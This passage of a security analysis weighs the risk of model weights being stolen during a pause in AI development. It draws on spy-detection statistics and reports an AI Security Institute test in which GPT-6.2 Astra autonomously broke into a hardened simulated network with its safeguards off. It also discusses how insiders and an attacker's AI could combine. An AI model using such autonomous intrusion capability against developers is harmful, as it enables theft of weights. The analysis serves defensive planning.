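Measures like these belong to the lower and middle security levels. In May 2025, Thiergart informally estimated that most frontier laboratories were finishing level 2 and working towards level 3, with a few starting on parts of level 4. The companies have hired many security staff since then.

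### How spies come to light

The longer a spy works, the more chances there are for something to go wrong. In Herbig's figures on American spies, 37 per cent of those who began before 1980 spied for at least five years, compared with 18 per cent of those who began after 1989. If the risk of stopping was the same every year, about 18 per cent of the earlier group and 29 per cent of the later one stopped each year, which gives a rough idea of how often something goes wrong.

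At those rates, between 36 and 55 per cent of spies would last three years. The real risk of exposure was probably lower, because some people in the study stopped without being caught, and the study leaves out undetected spies and the later careers of those who began shortly before it ended.

The evidence from hacking is similar. RAND writes that most advanced intruders stay in a network for years before anyone discovers them. Many of the national security experts it consulted said that the great majority of the major state operations they knew of had never become public.

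Some spies are caught because a source on the other side exposes them. Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent, spied for Moscow on and off from 1979 to 2001. The FBI identified him after buying a file from a former Russian intelligence officer, reportedly for $7 million. An ally's warning led to the discovery of the Soviet typewriter bugs, and a warning from Western intelligence reportedly exposed Saudi Arabia's alleged source at Twitter. An AI company cannot recruit foreign officers, so it depends on its government for this kind of help. A defector may come forward however careful the spy has been, and a long pause leaves more years for that to happen.

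Audits depend more on the defender's effort. CIA investigators compared Ames's bank deposits with the dates of his meetings with a Soviet diplomat, but only after years of lost agents and unexplained spending. Google reviewed Linwei Ding's past network activity only after it had another reason to suspect him. A developer with spare time and staff could make such reviews routine.

Mistakes also expose spies, as when Kevin Mallory's messages appeared on his own phone in front of the FBI. They mostly happen when a spy does something, such as copying a file, meeting a handler or spending the money. A planted employee who is still waiting for access has little to hide except a motive. Waiting is therefore safer than stealing, so the yearly rates above, which count from the start of spying, probably overstate the danger during preparation.

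The timing of detection matters more for weights than for most secrets. Ames and Hanssen supplied new information for years, so catching them late still prevented further losses. A frozen model needs to be stolen only once. If investigators expose the thief a month afterwards, they may prevent another theft, but the rival already has the file and the developer has no newer model to fall back on. Time helps the defender only if the spy is discovered before the first successful copy. Fischer found that just 7 per cent of recruited American spies were caught before they succeeded, but any damage counted as success, and stealing a guarded file of several terabytes is much harder.

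### Hacking that takes hours

An intelligence service has no reason to wait for a human agent if a computer can do the same job overnight. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published in December 2026 by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, reports results from AISI's hardest simulated company network. The network had stronger defences than AISI's earlier ones, and its designers did not deliberately leave a way in. Two OpenAI models broke through in every completed run, without human help.

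The newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in all 12 of its runs, while OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Astra's median time was 15.4 hours, at a cost of $168. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). AISI had spent five months building the network with a security firm, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had reviewed the design. AISI's chief executive said they had expected the network to hold for a lot longer.

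By money and time alone, that median run would fall into the lowest of RAND's five grades of attack, which allows $1,000 and several days. RAND assumed when it set those grades that skill was expensive because skilled people were. When a model can do original security research for less than $1,000, an attack's budget no longer indicates its quality.

The test conditions favored the attacker. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) stresses that the models ran with their cyber safeguards disabled, so ordinary customers would not get the same performance. Nobody was defending the network during the test, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. In a real company, 15 hours of probing might set off an alarm. Zero Energy was also not a model of an AI developer's most secure systems, and success there doesn't prove that the models could move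 several terabytes out unnoticed.

Still, a foreign service would use its own model, or a stolen or openly published one, with any restrictions removed, rather than OpenAI's product with the safeguards on. The result makes it hard to believe that a developer with ordinary corporate defences could keep its weights from such a service through even a six-month pause.

If all sides pause, the attackers' best models stop improving too, and defenders can use the same models to find and repair flaws for as long as the pause lasts. If one developer pauses alone, its rivals' models keep getting better at hacking, and a network that was safe in the first year may no longer be safe by the third.

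A hacking model also can't reach the weights from outside at level 5, because they are on an isolated network. Someone would have to carry the model in, or an implant would have to make the connection.

### Why good defences make patience worth more

Intelligence services substitute one method for another, so a slow operation adds little when a quick attack is likely to work. Suppose a quick attack has a 90 per cent chance of getting the weights, and a slow operation has an independent 30 per cent chance. The slow operation matters only if the quick one fails, so it raises the total chance from 90 to 93 per cent. Few services would commit three years and an agent's career to so small a gain.

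Now suppose the developer secures its network well enough that the quick attack works only 10 per cent of the time. The same slow operation then raises the attacker's overall chance of success from 10 to 37 per cent. That gain is nine times as large as before, although the agent is the same.

Securing the network is still worthwhile despite substitution, because it cuts the developer's total risk from 93 to 37 per cent. But most of the remaining risk comes from people and equipment, and RAND warns that extra spending against one type of attack does not make up for gaps in another. If the developer also cut the slow operation's chance of success from 30 to 5 per cent, the total risk would fall to about 15 per cent. The slow operation would still add 4.5 points to that total, compared with 3 when the network was weak.

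Quick and slow methods can also work together. The setup error in AISI's test gave the models a better starting position, and a planted employee with an ordinary login could give an attacker's AI a similar advantage. On a poorly divided network, the employee would then not need promotion to a job near the weights, so AI could shorten the lead time from years to however long it takes to get hired. Strict compartments and a rule that only tested and approved code may run near the weights would force the employee back to the slow route.

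### Where the length of a pause matters most

An invented example combines these effects. In each row, quick attacks can succeed from the first day, while slow operations start that day and take two years to become ready.

| Defences | Yearly chance of quick theft | Yearly chance of slow theft, from year three | Stolen within six months | Stolen within five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak throughout | 99% | 30% | 90% | Over 99% |
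| Strong against hackers, weak against insiders and implants | 2% | 30% | 1% | 69% |
| Strong throughout | 2% | 3% | 1% | 18% |

The length of the pause matters most in the middle row, where a five-year pause is 69 times as dangerous as a six-month one. With weak defences, the weights have probably been stolen before a slow operation gets started. With strong defences, a longer pause still adds risk, but much of the added risk comes from exposing the weights to quick attacks for longer.

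The example fits weights better than insights. People can leak an insight in conversation no matter how secure the network is, so there is always some quick way to steal insights, and the length of a pause matters less. Compartments make it matter somewhat more, because a spy may then need years to collect pieces that one talkative engineer could once have supplied.

A developer that starts in the top row will probably pass through the middle row before reaching the bottom one. It can repair software, shorten access lists and require two approvals fairly soon, but getting cleared staff, trusted suppliers and shielded buildings takes years. If it starts all of this on the day it pauses, slow operations may mature before the slower measures are in place, and the last of those could arrive just as boredom and budget cuts begin to weaken the other defences. A developer that starts two or three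 years before the pause could spend most of a long pause in the bottom row.
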